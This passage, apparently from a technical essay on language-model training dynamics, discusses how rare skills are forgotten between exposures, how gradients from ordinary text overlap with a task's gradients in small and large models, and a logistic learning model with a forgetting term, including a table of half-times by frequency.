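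Changes between insertions are better evidence of forgetting. In the narrow linear networks, the rare task's signal rose at each insertion and fell almost to zero before the next, while the wide networks retained some of the signal and added to it with later insertions. In OLMo, with 100 examples inserted every 100 steps, the larger models also retained more of each improvement.

To see whether other text was responsible, Huang and colleagues measured how similar the gradient from ordinary text was to the gradient that would improve the comparison task, in the first-layer neurons most involved in that task. On their scale, 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity was practically 0 (standard deviation 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model and averaged 0.10 (standard deviation 0.09) in the 20-million-parameter model.

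Ordinary text thus disturbs these neurons much more in the small model. Part of the reason is that random directions line up more by chance when there are fewer dimensions. The small model's layers are about 11 times narrower, which alone would make chance similarities about 3.3 times as large. This is compatible with the idea that larger models have more room. But only a negative similarity undoes learning, and the average in the small model is positive, so the measurement shows that the gradients overlap but not that the overlap erases the task.

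### Forgetting in the multiplicative model

The ceiling calculation assumes a fixed gain per exposure. Forgetting can be added to the multiplicative model as well. If other text, or the optimiser's own habit of shrinking parameters, reduces a skill's strength at a rate d, the equation becomes

dR/dt = 2ηpR(S − R) − dR

The solution is still a logistic curve, but its rate falls from 2ηpS to 2ηpS − d, and its final strength falls from S to S − d/(2ηp). Below the frequency p* = d/(2ηS), the rate is negative, so the skill shrinks from the start. The table uses the earlier values, η = 0.05, S = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, with d = 0.0008, which gives p* = 0.008.

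| Frequency p | Half-time without forgetting | Half-time with forgetting | Final strength with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | step 691 | step 742 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | step 3,453 | step 5,329 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | step 6,907 | step 26,467 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | step 13,814 | Never takes off | 0 |

For common skills, the half-time is nearly proportional to 1/p, but it grows much faster near the threshold. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern for biographies. But their capacity theory also predicts a threshold, so the similarity doesn't show that forgetting is the cause.

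Unlike the original formula, this version also includes an effect of model size. If larger models forget more slowly, they have a lower threshold and learn skills just above it much sooner. This might partly explain why larger Pythia models learn to copy earlier.

Forgetting hardly changes the shape of the curve. The log-time slope at half strength is 6.9 without forgetting. With forgetting, it is 6.8 for the most common skill in the table and 5.3 at p = 0.01. A skill that is learned despite the competition should therefore still rise along a steep S, so this kind of forgetting can't account for the slopes near 1 that Frank measured for words.
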